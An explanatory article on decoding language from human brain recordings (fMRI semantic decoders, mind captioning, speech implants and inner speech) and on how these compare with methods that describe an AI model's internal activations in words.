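# Decoding Language from Human Brain Recordings: Lessons for Putting AI Internal States into Words

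## What does it mean to decode language from a brain or from an AI model?

Brain-to-language decoding means producing text or speech from a recording of a person's brain activity. A computer program trained on earlier recordings uses a new one to estimate the words the person was hearing, trying to say or silently thinking. The main medical hope is to restore communication to people who have lost their speech through a stroke or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses the body. Neuroscientists also use decoders to study how the brain represents language. Many decoders now contain a language model, the kind of AI system behind a chatbot, so their output tends to read like ordinary prose whether or not it is correct.

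A newer line of research tries to put the internal states of AI models into words. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, calculates with them, and converts the result back into text. People cannot read the intermediate numbers, so several groups now train a second language model to describe them in English. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced one such method in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which likens the numbers to neural activity in the human brain. How far this comparison holds depends on details, starting with the recording.

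### What the instruments record

Nerve cells signal electrically, and busy brain tissue draws extra blood. Every method in use measures one or the other.

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures brain activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. When part of the brain works harder, more blood flows to it and brings more oxygen than the cells use. Haemoglobin, the molecule that carries oxygen, behaves differently in a magnetic field with and without its oxygen, and the scanner detects the change. The result is a three-dimensional image of the brain made of cubes a few millimetres on a side. fMRI requires no surgery, but the person has to lie inside a large, immobile machine.

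Electroencephalography (EEG) measures the voltages that the brain's electrical currents produce on the scalp. *A Survey on Bridging EEG Signals and Generative AI* (Shukla, Torres and colleagues, 2025) describes headsets with 12 to 256 electrodes. These track brain activity millisecond by millisecond, but the skull and scalp weaken and blur the signal, so it is hard to tell where in the brain it came from. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic fields that the same currents produce. Bone distorts these fields much less, so MEG locates activity better than EEG does, but its equipment costs more and it misses currents that point straight out of the head.

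Intracranial recording measures brain activity from inside the skull. Surgeons lay a sheet of electrodes on the surface of the brain (electrocorticography, or ECoG), insert thin probes deep into it, or press small grids of needles, called microelectrode arrays, into its outer layer. Microelectrode arrays can pick up the firing of single neurons or small clusters. Because these methods require surgery, the participants are patients, such as people with epilepsy whose doctors need the electrodes to plan treatment, or people with paralysis who have volunteered for a trial. Each electrode also records only the tissue near it.

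| Method | What it measures | Detail in space | Detail in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| fMRI | Blood oxygen across the brain | Millimetres | Seconds |
| EEG | Voltages on the scalp | Centimetres | Milliseconds |
| MEG | Magnetic fields outside the head | Somewhat under a centimetre | Milliseconds |
| ECoG and depth probes | Voltages on or in the brain | Millimetres, near the contacts | Under a millisecond |
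| Microelectrode arrays | Firing of neurons near each needle | Single neurons or small clusters | Under a millisecond |

Most of these figures come from *Linguistics and human brain* (Zhang, Chai and colleagues, 2026). For the bottom row, the survey *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an implant with 256 microelectrodes whose voltages researchers sampled 30,000 times a second.

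The "seconds" in the fMRI row makes it hard to separate one word from the next. Zhang and colleagues put the peak of the blood response at six to eight seconds after the neurons fire. The response to a brief burst of activity rises and falls over roughly ten seconds, according to Physics World's *Decoder generates language from non-invasive brain scans*. A storyteller says more than 20 words in that time, all of which can affect one image. Alexander Huth, who co-led the fMRI study that the article describes, said that "we always see words mashed together". A program could correct for a fixed delay by shifting the recording back, but this would not separate the overlapping responses.

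Faster scanning would not solve this, because the blood response is slow and more frequent images would still blend the same words. Huth's team took an image every two seconds, or about five during each response, and each image held a different blend of overlapping words. The blending best preserves what neighbouring words have in common, such as the topic of a passage and the general course of events in it, and mostly loses specific word choices, such as "car" or "automobile".

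### What the person is doing at the time

Heard speech is the easiest case to study. Researchers play a recorded story, so they know every word and when it was spoken, and they can train a decoder on hours of such material. Silent reading is similar, except that the reader sets the pace and can skip words or go back.

Attempted speech is speech that a person tries to produce, even if paralysis prevents any sound. Most implants for people with paralysis decode it. The researcher usually shows a sentence on a screen and asks the participant to try to say it, so the researcher knows the words but not exactly when the participant attempts each one.

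Inner speech is words that a person says silently to themselves without trying to speak, and it leaves no outside record. A researcher can ask a participant to say a given sentence inwardly and use sensors on the face to check that the muscles stay still, but has to trust that the participant said the sentence. Yang and colleagues add that everyday inner speech varies in form and can be highly condensed, so a full sentence rehearsed on cue represents only part of it.

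These conditions differ as much in the instructions participants receive as in anatomy. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025) recorded from four people who could not speak intelligibly because of ALS or a stroke. The participants tried to say seven one-syllable words aloud, mimed them, listened to them, read them, and said them inwardly in three ways, including imagining the movements of speaking and imagining another person's voice. The brain patterns for a given word were similar across most of these conditions, though weaker for inner speech. This overlap is one reason people worry that implants could reveal private thoughts.

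### Picking, transcribing and getting the gist

Reports that a machine has turned brain activity into words cover achievements of very different difficulty.

The most modest form of decoding is identifying an item from a list. In *Toward a universal decoder of linguistic meaning from brain activation*, Pereira, Lou and colleagues (2018) used fMRI to scan 16 people while they thought about the meanings of 180 words. For each scan, the decoder produced a list of 300 numbers that represented a meaning. The researchers then ranked all 180 words by how similar their own lists were to the decoder's. On a scale from 0 (the right word ranked last) to 1 (the right word ranked first), the average score was 0.74. That places the right word around 48th out of 180, compared with around 90th for guessing. The scans clearly held information about meaning, but nobody could have used them to identify a word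 with confidence.

Exact transcription means recovering each word, in order, from a large vocabulary. A person who uses an implant to ask for a particular medicine needs this. A semantic decoder is a program built to recover only the gist, or meaning. *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* (2023), a summary from the US National Institutes of Health, which partly funded Huth's work, gives an example. When a participant in the scanner heard "I don't have my driver's license yet", the decoder produced "she has not even started to learn to drive yet".

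The form of the output does not show which of these tasks a system performs. A program that chooses among 50 stored sentences prints grammatical English even when it chooses the wrong sentence.

### How researchers score the words

The usual measure for transcription is the word error rate. A program lines up the decoded text with the true text and finds the smallest number of edits that separate them: substitutions (S), deletions of words the decoder missed (D), and insertions of words it added (I). It divides the total by the number of words in the true text (N):

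word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

The driving-licence sentence has seven words and the decoder's version has ten. Only "yet" matches. The other six words of the original count as substitutions and the three extra words as insertions, which makes nine errors over seven words, a word error rate of 129%. The rate can exceed 100% because a decoder can add any number of words. If a different decoder had produced "I do have my driver's license now", with two substitutions, its rate would be only 29%, even though that sentence means the opposite of what the participant heard.

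Word error rate is still the right measure for a transcription device, since the goal is to recover the exact words. In the study by Kunz and colleagues, two participants silently said sentences on cue, and the word error rates ranged from 26% to 54% with a 125,000-word vocabulary. Character error rate applies the same formula to letters, so decoding "have" as "has" counts as a small error rather than a whole wrong word.

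BLEU comes from machine translation, and here a higher score is better. Its simplest version, BLEU-1, is the share of decoded words that also occur in the true text, with a penalty for output that is too short. The decoder's sentence about learning to drive scores 1 out of 10 on BLEU-1, while the sentence with the opposite meaning scores 5 out of 7. The full version of BLEU also counts matching runs of two, three and four words, and would give the driving sentence zero.

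Researchers who care about gist therefore use measures of similar meaning. The most common takes its name from the paper that introduced it, *BERTScore* (2019). A language model called BERT converts each word, in its context, into a list of numbers. BERTScore then pairs every decoded word with the most similar word in the true text and averages the similarities (precision), does the same starting from the true text (recall), and combines the two averages into one score. "Drive" can therefore get credit for being close to "driver's". But as Yang and colleagues point out, such a measure may also reward a paraphrase that gets a name wrong or drops a "not". One remedy they cite is to have people read the decoded text of a story and answer questions about the original.

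A decoder's score means little without the chance level, the score that guessing would produce. With seven equally likely words, guessing is right 14.3% of the time. One participant in the study by Kunz and colleagues reached 72.6% on words they imagined speaking. Pereira and colleagues also ran a two-way test, in which the decoder had to match two scans to two words, and their participants averaged 77%. That result is weaker despite the higher score, because guessing gives 50%. A small sample can also make a decoder look better than it is. Someone guessing the results of 20 coin flips will get at least 14 right about 6% of the time.

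When a decoder produces free text, there is no list of options, so the chance level isn't a simple fraction. Even a useless decoder scores above zero on BLEU-1 or BERTScore, because unrelated English sentences share common words and grammar. Researchers have to measure the chance level, for instance by giving the decoder random numbers in place of the recording to get a noise baseline.

### Layers, activations and verbalizers

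A language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to predict what comes next. It splits its input into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a series of layers of calculation, each of which updates every token's list using the lists for the tokens before it. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's list into a prediction of the next token.

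An activation is the list of numbers a model computes at one layer for one piece of text, usually a single token. When a model processes the sentence about the driving licence, the first layer's list for "yet" reflects little more than the word itself. In a middle layer, the list may also reflect that the speaker cannot legally drive, that the tone is casual, and what sort of sentence is likely to follow. Researchers can copy the list exactly, but in a large model it contains thousands of numbers, and no single number has an obvious meaning.

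A verbalizer is a language model that receives such an activation from the model under study, called the target model, and describes it in words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind Anthropic's announcement, the verbalizer gets a fixed written instruction with a gap in it. The researchers insert the target model's activation into the gap, where the numbers for an ordinary word would go, and the verbalizer then writes a few short paragraphs. For "yet" it might write that the text concerns a speaker, probably a teenager, who has not learned to drive. The original sentence never mentions a teenager. The target model may have inferred that detail or the verbalizer may have invented it, and a reader can't tell which from the description alone.

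*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a growing family of verbalizers. Some answer a researcher's questions about an activation and are trained on examples with known answers. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) instead pairs the verbalizer with a second model that must rebuild the activation from the description alone. Its score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is 0 if the rebuilt activation is no closer to the original than the average activation is, and 1 if it matches the original exactly.

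The table below sets the two problems next to each other.

| | Decoding a brain | Describing an AI model's activations |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers record | Blood oxygen, voltages or magnetic fields, from all or part of the brain | The exact list of numbers at a chosen layer |
| What they know about the input | Heard speech: every word and its timing. Attempted or inner speech: the cue, or the person's own report | The full text that the target model received |
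| What the decoder learns from | Recordings paired with known words, usually from the same person | Activations paired with known answers or summaries, or success at rebuilding the activation |
| What counts as a correct answer | The words heard or cued, or their meaning | A known fact about the text, or a close match between the rebuilt and original activation; no direct check exists for a model's unstated beliefs |

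## How does an fMRI decoder turn a scan into sentences?

*Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings* (2023) describes the decoder that turned "I don't have my driver's license yet" into a sentence about learning to drive. Jerry Tang, Amanda LeBel, Shailee Jain and Alexander Huth developed it at the University of Texas at Austin. A language model generates possible texts, another model predicts the brain activity each text would cause, and the decoder keeps the texts whose predicted activity best matches the scan.

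Earlier decoders worked in the opposite direction, from the scan to a meaning. Pereira and colleagues fitted a regression that converted each scan into 300 numbers representing its meaning. They trained it on single words, then applied it to scans of people reading short passages on subjects such as clarinets and bone fractures. It could tell apart even two sentences from the same passage more often than chance, but it could only choose between sentences the researchers supplied, not write its own. They also represented each sentence by the average of its words' numbers, so "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" would have had identical numbers.

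### Predicting a scan from words

The Texas team began by scanning three people while each listened to 16 hours of spoken stories. A later paper from the same laboratory, *How Many Bytes Can You Take Out Of Brain-To-Text Decoding?* (Antonello, Tang and colleagues, 2024), used 20 hours per person, or about 95 stories over 20 sessions, which produced roughly 33,000 images of each brain. Long recordings of a few people seem to suit the task better than short recordings of many. *Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition for Decoding Natural Speech with Limited Participants* (2025) found this with a different decoder and eight participants, though it limits the claim to datasets of about that size.

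Before a program can relate a story to a scan, the story's words must be converted into numbers. The team ran the transcripts through GPT-1, a small language model from 2018, and saved the list of numbers (the activation) that its ninth layer computed for each word.

The next step is to build an encoding model, a model that predicts brain activity from features of the words a person hears, reads or thinks. It treats each small cube of the brain image, called a voxel, separately:

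predicted activity of a voxel = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The x's are the numbers from GPT-1, and the w's are weights that the program fits to that voxel. Since the blood response lags behind the words, the x's include numbers for words spoken several seconds earlier. Each voxel then has so many weights that an ordinary regression would fit much of the random noise in the recordings. The team used ridge regression, which limits this by penalising large weights. Of roughly 100,000 voxels, the decoder uses the 10,000 that the encoding model predicts best.

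Working in this direction avoids much of the difficulty with overlapping words, because the words are given and the encoding model only has to add up their expected contributions to each image.

### Weighing the scan against the language model

A decoder has to estimate the words from the scan, while an encoding model predicts the scan from the words. Bayes' rule connects the two:

p(text | recording) ∝ p(recording | text) × p(text)

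The left side is the probability that the person heard a certain text, given the recording. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The full rule also divides by the probability of the recording, which is the same for every candidate text and so does not change their ranking.

The encoding model gives p(recording | text), the probability of a recording given a text. Its predictions never match a scan exactly, so Antonello and colleagues treat the mismatch as random noise with a bell-shaped distribution. The further a scan is from the prediction for a text, the less probable it is under that text. The researchers estimate the noise from the model's errors on stories left out of its training, including which voxels tend to have errors together. If the errors in two voxels usually go in the same direction at the same time, a match in both is weaker evidence than a match in two voxels whose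 errors are unrelated.

The other term, p(text), is the language-model prior, the probability that the decoder's language model assigns to a text without using any recording. It is higher for fluent English and for descriptions of common events.

An example with invented numbers shows how the two terms interact. Suppose a person hears "we crossed the lake on a sledge", and the decoder is choosing between that phrase and "we crossed the lake in a boat". The language model gives the sledge a prior of 0.1 and the boat 0.9. The observed brain activity is three times as probable if the person heard "on a sledge" as it is if they heard "in a boat". Multiplying gives 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 for the sledge and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for the boat. The probability of the sledge is therefore 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.9) = 0.25, so the decoder should still choose the boat, even though the scan alone favours the sledge.

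If the scan favours the sledge by 20 to 1, its probability rises to 2 / (2 + 0.9) = 0.69. At 9 to 1, the two phrases are equally probable. If the scan contains no information, the ratio is 1 to 1 and the probabilities stay at 0.9 and 0.1. The decoder would then print a sensible sentence about a boat without using any information from the person's brain.

### Searching for the text

No computer could apply this rule to every possible text. *The Capacity of Thought* (Suvakovic, Grant-Richards and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the Texas decoder with a vocabulary of 4,668 words, which allows more than 10⁷³ sequences of 20 words. The decoder instead uses a beam search, which builds the text a little at a time. It holds a fixed number of partial texts, and GPT-1 suggests likely next words for each. The encoding model then predicts the brain activity for every extended version. The decoder keeps the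 versions whose predicted activity best matches the scan, and repeats these steps until the scan ends.

Keeping several versions lets the decoder correct some mistakes. "Boat" may match better at first, but the blood response to a word lasts for several images, and "sledge" may match the later ones better. The decoder can then switch to the version with "sledge", but only if it hasn't already dropped it.

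The search applies the prior more crudely than the formula does. It uses GPT-1's probabilities to select candidate words, then ranks them by how well they match the scan. "Sledge" can win on modest evidence if it is a candidate, but if GPT-1 gives it too low a probability to be one, the decoder can't choose it however well it matches the scan.

### Heard stories, imagined stories and silent films

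The team tested the decoder on stories it had not been trained on. According to UT Austin's *Brain Activity Decoder Can Reveal Stories in People's Minds* (2023), the text closely matched the intended meaning about half the time. In one story, the speaker did not know whether to scream, cry or run away, and instead said "Leave me alone!" The decoder's text also mentioned screaming and crying, then continued, "she just said, 'I told you to leave me alone.'" As with the driving licence, "I" had become "she". In Science News' *Neuroscientists decoded people's thoughts using brain scans*, Huth said of the decoder, "It doesn't know who is doing what to whom." The researchers could not explain why it struggled with pronouns.

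The decoder's output is a poor transcript. The researcher Andy Matuschak, in notes on an earlier draft of the study, gives a word error rate of 0.92 to 0.94. Suvakovic and colleagues list the original scores for one participant on one story as 0.23 to 0.25 on BLEU-1 and about 0.81 on BERTScore. Their own copy of the decoder averaged 0.18 on BLEU-1 and 0.81 on BERTScore for three other stories from the same participant, so fewer than one decoded word in five occurred in the true text. The BERTScore is less impressive than it looks, because a different system in their study scored 0.77 with text that shared almost no words with the story it was meant to decode (a BLEU-1 of 0.003).

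The Texas researchers report how far a decoder's score lies above chance. They have the language model write text without any brain data, score that text, and express the decoder's lead in standard deviations, which measure how much the chance scores vary. In *Semantic decoding across participants and stimulus modalities* (Tang and Huth, 2024), the decoder scored 15.3 standard deviations above chance with 10 hours of training stories per person. That rules out luck, but a reader still might not be able to follow the story from the decoded text.

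Antonello and colleagues raised the average score from 16 to 23 standard deviations with two changes. They took the word features from Llama-2, a much larger language model, and they combined the output of up to 50 decoders, each trained with a different story left out. They then ran a second search for the text most similar in meaning to all the outputs. The decoded texts give a better idea of the results than the scores do. In one test story, the narrator describes living with someone who has a very bad temper. For the participant with the highest score, the decoder produced "my dad is an alcoholic he was always abusive", which captures the situation but adds the father and the drinking. At about the same point, another participant's text was about an upset girl and an angry narrator, and the third participant's text was general advice about doing the right thing.

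The scans contain more information than these texts suggest. In another test, the researchers gave the encoding model the words the person had heard, mixed with more than 140,000 alternatives. For the best participant, the model ranked the true words first for over 30% of about 900 images. Picking the right words from a list is easier than generating them, because the decoder's search may never propose them. Antonello and colleagues therefore think that a better prior could help more than better predictions of brain activity. They also showed that the encoding model could be improved. Replacing its predictions with the average of the person's real responses to nine repeats of the story added at least 2.7 bits of information per image, and each bit halves the number of candidates left. Computing time is another obstacle, since their best decoder needed about 500 hours on a data-centre chip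 for a 15-minute scan.

The information is also spread widely across the brain. The 2023 team tested three language-related regions separately, and by most measures the decoder beat chance with each one. NIH reports that with data from either the prefrontal region or an area where the parietal, temporal and occipital lobes meet, the decoder could reproduce most of the word sequences decoded from the whole brain.

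The team then tested the decoders, still trained only on heard speech, on imagined speech and silent films. Participants silently told themselves one of five short stories they had rehearsed, and the researchers could identify which one from the decoded text. This shows that imagined speech resembles heard speech closely enough for the decoder to pick up some of it, but choosing among five known stories is far easier than decoding an unscripted thought. Participants also watched four short films without sound, and the decoder accurately described some of the events in them, even though it had no spoken words to rely on.

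### When participants resist

The researchers also tested whether a person could block the decoder. While a story played, participants silently named animals, imagined animals or told themselves a different story. The decoder failed to recover the story they were hearing, and in the animal-naming test it produced nonsense, according to the newspaper The Columbian. Decoders also gave unintelligible results for people whose scans they had not been trained on. Tang and Huth have since transferred decoders between people, though the new person still had to cooperate in the scanner.

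These tests show that the 2023 decoder needed a willing participant both during training and when the researchers used it. Huth said that training requires a person to lie still and pay attention for up to 15 hours. The tests are weaker evidence that a person can keep all thoughts private. The team measured whether the decoder recovered the story a participant heard, but someone who silently tells a different story is producing the kind of material the decoder partly recovered in the imagined-story test. Resistance also takes continuous effort. Antonello and colleagues, whose decoder scored over 40% higher than the earlier one, recommend repeating such evaluations as the methods improve.

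### Mind captioning

The silent films suggested that a decoder might not need language in the scanner. In *Mind captioning*, Horikawa (2025) trained a decoder entirely on scans of people watching videos. Six native Japanese speakers each spent about 17 hours in the experiments. They watched 2,180 short silent clips, and online workers wrote 20 English captions for each clip.

A language model called DeBERTa-large converted the captions into lists of numbers, which Horikawa averaged for each clip. Horikawa then trained a linear regression to predict those numbers from the scan. This step is closer to Pereira and colleagues' method than to the Texas decoder, since it predicts features of meaning directly from brain activity. Horikawa deliberately kept it linear because a more flexible captioning program can take a list of objects, such as a man and a horse, and write that the man is riding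 the horse, even if the brain activity contained no information about riding.

The second stage looks for a description whose own numbers match the ones decoded from the brain. It starts from a placeholder for an unknown word and repeats the following steps 100 times:

1. The program hides some words in each of its current descriptions, or inserts a gap between words.
2. A second language model, RoBERTa-large, suggests words for the gaps that suit the words on both sides. "A man is running" might become "a man is swimming" or "a dog is running".
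3. DeBERTa-large converts every new description into numbers. The program compares them with the numbers decoded from the brain, applies a small penalty for length and keeps the best five.

In each round, the program starts with five descriptions, hides words in each one in five different ways, and fills the gaps in each result in five ways. It then compares up to 130 candidates, made up of as many as 125 new descriptions and the previous five. Unlike the Texas decoder, it can change any word at any time, which suits videos because they have no first or last word.

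Horikawa tested the method on 72 clips that the decoder had not seen, averaging five scans of each to reduce noise. The descriptions began as fragments and became sentences. To score them, Horikawa checked whether each description was closer to the captions of the right video than to those of 99 others. This was true about 50% of the time for all six participants, compared with 1% for guessing.

Participants then recalled the clips with their eyes closed. For those who did best, the decoder's descriptions identified the recalled video among 100 nearly 40% of the time. But the participants had practised beforehand, and they read a sentence describing the clip just before each trial. Because the blood response is slow, the brain's response to that sentence could have partly carried over into the recall period. When Horikawa applied the decoder to the reading period, the results were worse,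 and close to chance for most participants, so reading alone is unlikely to explain the recall result. The experiment still provides little evidence about memories that arise without a cue, though.

Horikawa also examined whether the sentence structure came from the brain or from RoBERTa-large. Shuffling a description's words made it match the decoded numbers less well, and the original order matched better than every full shuffle. When he trained the decoder on captions with scrambled words, the method produced incoherent strings of relevant words, so RoBERTa-large could not create order by itself. But shuffled descriptions still identified videos fairly well, which means much of the accuracy comes from having the right words in any order. Web videos mostly show ordinary events, and Horikawa acknowledges that the method might describe "a man bites a dog" as a dog biting a man.

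The language network is a set of regions in the temporal and frontal lobes that respond more strongly to sentences than to strings of made-up words. Surprisingly, when Horikawa removed these regions from the data, accuracy stayed at almost 50%, and for recalled videos it fell only slightly. Decoding from the language network alone was much less accurate. Information about who is doing what in a scene therefore exists outside the regions that process language. This could matter for people with aphasia, who have lost language through damage to those regions, although all six participants were healthy. The result also means that the English sentences are not a transcript of anything the participants said to themselves. One participant knew little English, and the output was in English because the captions were.

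### Do pictures and words share a code?

Decoders that work on both stories and films suggest that the brain may store meanings in a form that doesn't depend on whether they arrived as words or pictures. Nikolaus, Mozafari and colleagues, in *Modality-agnostic decoding of vision and language from fMRI*, tested how well decoding carries over between pictures and words. They showed six people more than 8,000 items each, some as photographs and some as written captions, and trained decoders on the photographs, on the captions or on both. The decoders produced numbers rather than text, and were scored on whether those numbers were closer to the right item than to another one, so guessing gives 50%.

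A decoder trained only on captions was right 73% of the time for photographs, and one trained only on photographs was right 68% of the time for captions. Training on both gave the best average, 82%. It did not improve the decoding of photographs, but it raised accuracy on captions by about 3.6 percentage points compared with training on captions alone. The combined decoder also did best when participants imagined scenes, at 72% compared with 69% and 70% for the other two decoders, though each participant imagined only three scenes.

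A reviewer for the journal eLife objected that "Shared decoding ≠ abstraction". People may picture a scene while they read its caption, or silently name what they see in a photograph. Either would produce similar brain activity in both conditions without any abstract code. The experiment may even have encouraged this, because participants had to press a button whenever a caption matched the photograph before it or a photograph matched the caption before it.

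Nikolaus and colleagues accepted the point. They now call the patterns "modality-invariant", meaning only that the patterns overlap substantially between pictures and words, and leave open whether the patterns are abstract. They wanted a decoder that works without information about what kind of item a person is looking at, and an overlap is enough for that, whatever causes it.

Another reviewer doubted that training on both photographs and captions makes a decoder rely more on shared patterns. The researchers replied that if pictures and words had nothing in common in the brain, adding scans of people viewing photographs would only have added noise and could not have improved caption decoding. This is good evidence of some overlap, but it does not show that the combined decoder found a different kind of pattern, because that decoder also had far more training data, which the researchers cite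 as a reason for its success. The reviewer remained unconvinced after the revision.

The same objection applies to the silent films in the Texas study, since participants may have narrated them in their heads. Horikawa's decoder still worked without data from the language network, which makes silent narration a less likely explanation for mind captioning. But the remaining regions include much of the visual system, and a decoder could use information there about a particular scene even if the brain had no abstract code shared by pictures and words.

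## What can implants read, and do they pick up words a person keeps private?

Electrodes inside the skull avoid fMRI's main difficulty, the slow blood response, so a decoder can follow speech sound by sound. The New York Times (2025) describes how Casey Harrell, a man with ALS, used them. As he tried to say words, a computer learned over time to predict almost 6,000 of them with 97.5% accuracy. It could then speak them in a voice based on recordings from before his illness.

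Harrell wanted the computer to say those words. Erin Kunz, a neuroscientist at Stanford University, and her colleagues wondered whether such a device might also say words that its user had only thought.

### From voltages to sentences

Most speech implants record from the speech motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls the lips, tongue, jaw and voice box. Their decoders estimate phonemes, the units of sound that distinguish one word from another, such as the "p" in "pear" and the "b" in "bear". The system that Kunz and colleagues used is typical:

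1. Grids of 64 microelectrodes record voltages. Every 10 or 20 milliseconds, a computer counts how often the voltage at each electrode crosses a threshold, a sign that nearby neurons have fired, and measures the strength of the signal.
2. A recurrent neural network, a program that carries information forward from one moment to the next, turns these measurements into probabilities. Every 80 milliseconds it gives one for each of 39 phonemes and one for silence.
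3. A language model looks for the sequence of words that best fits both the phonemes and ordinary English. It contains the pronunciations of up to 125,000 words and statistics on which words tend to follow which.
4. The computer displays the sentence and reads it aloud.

The network has to learn without a record of exactly when a participant attempted each sound. For "good", the correct output over six time steps might be G, G, UH, UH, UH, D or G, UH, UH, D, D, D. Both reduce to G-UH-D when the repeats are merged. A method called connectionist temporal classification adds up the probabilities of every possible timing and adjusts the network to raise the total, so the only label it needs is the sentence on the screen.

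The language model uses context to choose between words that the network finds about equally likely, such as "pear" and "bear" after "I ate a ripe". Unlike fMRI scans, which mostly preserve meaning, an implant's recordings provide evidence about sound, roughly 12 times a second. The decoder can therefore recover exact words, and its mistakes are more likely to sound like the right word than to mean the same thing.

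### Recording meaning inside the skull

Implants in the speech motor cortex cannot help everyone who has lost speech. In expressive aphasia, damage to the frontal lobe impairs language production itself, so there may be no planned speech sounds for a decoder to read. In *Decoding lexical semantic information in temporoparietal cortices*, Lee, Lei and colleagues (2026) looked for the meanings of words further back in the brain, in the temporal and parietal lobes. They recorded from 12 people with epilepsy who already had electrodes implanted for medical monitoring.

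The participants named pictures, and seven of them also named things from spoken descriptions. A program used electrical activity between 70 and 200 cycles a second to choose which of six categories each thing belonged to. For the pictures, it also chose among 15 words. It beat chance for every participant in both tasks. Accuracy peaked before the person began to speak, and for pictures the peak came roughly 500 to 700 milliseconds after the picture appeared.

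To test whether a decoder of this kind might only be detecting what a picture looks like, the researchers compared the brain activity with two sets of numbers for each item, one from language software and one from image-recognition software. The language numbers fitted the brain activity better. Some areas, including parts of the underside of the temporal lobe, also carried usable information in both tasks, one of which involved no pictures.

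That makes a purely visual explanation unlikely, but both tasks ended with the person saying a name, so the common signal could come from retrieving the word rather than from the idea behind it. This matters for people with aphasia, who may still have the idea but not the word. Choosing among 15 known words is also far from producing sentences, and resembles the list test that Pereira and colleagues ran with fMRI. The conference abstract reports only that accuracy was above chance, which for 15 equally likely words means anything over 6.7%.

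### Inner speech as a weaker copy

Kunz and colleagues worked with four volunteers in a clinical trial of implants, identified as T12, T15, T16 and T17. T12, a 68-year-old woman, and T15, a 45-year-old man, had ALS. T16, a 52-year-old woman, had survived a brainstem stroke about 19 years before she joined the trial. These three could still make sounds, but strangers could not understand them. T17, a 33-year-old man with ALS, depended on a ventilator and could move only his eyes.

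In the seven-word test, the researchers chose words with no sounds in common and gave a simple classifier half a second of brain activity for each attempt. The 72.6% accuracy for imagined words mentioned earlier came from T12, and it rose to 97.9% when she tried to say the words aloud. For T16, the classifier was more accurate on words she heard (92.1%) than on words she tried to say (80.0%). An implant in a "motor" area may therefore respond to other people's speech as well as its user's. Accuracy depended heavily on where the electrodes were, and several grids, including one in an area that controls the hand, gave no usable information about any of the words.

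People can rehearse a word silently without moving their mouth, and there are two possible explanations. The brain might use separate patterns of activity for inner and attempted speech, with only the attempted pattern reaching the muscles. Or it might use the same pattern for both, with inner speech too weak to trigger movement. To test this, the researchers treated the activity for each of seven words as a point in a space with 128 dimensions, two for each electrode on a grid. In inner speech, the points kept roughly the same arrangement but lay closer together. For T12, the distances between imagined words were about 52% of those between attempted words, which supports the idea that inner speech is a weaker version of the same pattern.

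The researchers had recorded each kind of speech in a separate block, however, and the average activity at an electrode drifts over time. They could not tell whether a difference in average activity between blocks came from drift or from the kind of speech. They therefore ran a new experiment that mixed attempted and inner speech at random, and found a consistent difference between the two. They call it the motor-intent dimension. Let c_attempted be the average of all the points for attempted words and c_inner the average for inner words. The dimension is the direction from one average to the other, scaled to a length of one:

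v = (c_attempted − c_inner) / ‖c_attempted − c_inner‖

They could then remove this difference from any recording x by subtracting the part of it that lies along v:

x_new = x − (x · v)v

After this subtraction, a classifier identified the words about as well as before, but it confused attempted words with inner ones much more often. So the brain activity contains fairly separate information about which word a person has in mind and whether they are trying to say it. T17 also had the signal for trying to speak, although his attempts produced no visible movement.

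### Silent sentences in real time

Kunz said in Scientific American's *New Brain Device Is First to Read Out Inner Speech* that earlier research had found attempting to speak "was tiring" and limited in speed. A device that decoded inner speech could spare users that effort. Participants T12, T15 and T16 tested one by silently saying sentences shown on a screen, at their own pace and using whichever form of inner speech they found easiest. In the large-vocabulary tests, T15 imagined moving his mouth and hearing a well-known actor's voice come out.

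The researchers trained each decoder on up to an hour of inner speech, plus earlier recordings of attempted speech. With a 50-word vocabulary, the word error rate was 14% for T15, 24% for T12 and 33% for T16. Only T15 and T16 tried the 125,000-word vocabulary, with error rates of 26% to 54%. Those rates are rough because they come from three sessions with 15, 25 and 29 test sentences. The 95% confidence interval for the worst session runs from 42.5% to 65.3%. Even in the best session, about one word in four was wrong, so the device is far less reliable than Harrell's. All three participants still preferred inner speech to attempted speech, because it took less effort and drew less attention to their appearance.

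In a further test that bears more directly on privacy, the researchers took decoders trained only on attempted speech and ran them on recordings of inner speech. The decoders did better than chance for all three people, so a device not designed to read inner speech can still respond to it.

Doing better than chance doesn't require accurate decoding here, though. The researchers estimated chance by shuffling the decoded sentences and comparing each with the wrong prompt, and even a decoder with an error rate above 100% can beat that baseline. T12's decoder had an unusually high error rate because it produced many more words than she had said, including duplicates. The test shows that inner speech affects the decoder's output, but not that anyone could have read T12's sentences from it.

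### Words that nobody asked them to say

Repeating a sentence from a screen differs from thinking privately, so Kunz and colleagues looked for tasks in which people would probably talk to themselves without being told to.

In one task, T12 saw three arrows, such as up, right, up, and had to remember them for a few seconds before moving a joystick in those directions. Many people would remember them by silently repeating "up, right, up". The researchers trained classifiers on neural activity from the two seconds before she could move, to distinguish sequences that differed in only one position, such as up-right-up and down-right-up. Guessing would be right half the time, and the classifiers did better than that for all three positions.

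But T12 was also preparing to move her hand, and the electrodes might have picked up that plan. Two further tasks tested this. In one, she saw only one arrow, so she made the same kind of movement but had no list to rehearse. In the other, she saw a drawing of three connected lines, so she planned three movements but could remember them as a picture. The classifiers could not identify the directions in either task. The researchers also asked her to memorise arrows either as words or as an image, and the classifiers did better at every position with words. Classifiers trained on her attempts to say the names of directions aloud also identified directions above chance during her silent rehearsal.

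The evidence for inner speech in T12 is therefore good. The effect was weaker in T16, appearing only for the first arrow and only after the cue to move. People memorise things differently, and the strength of the signal may differ too.

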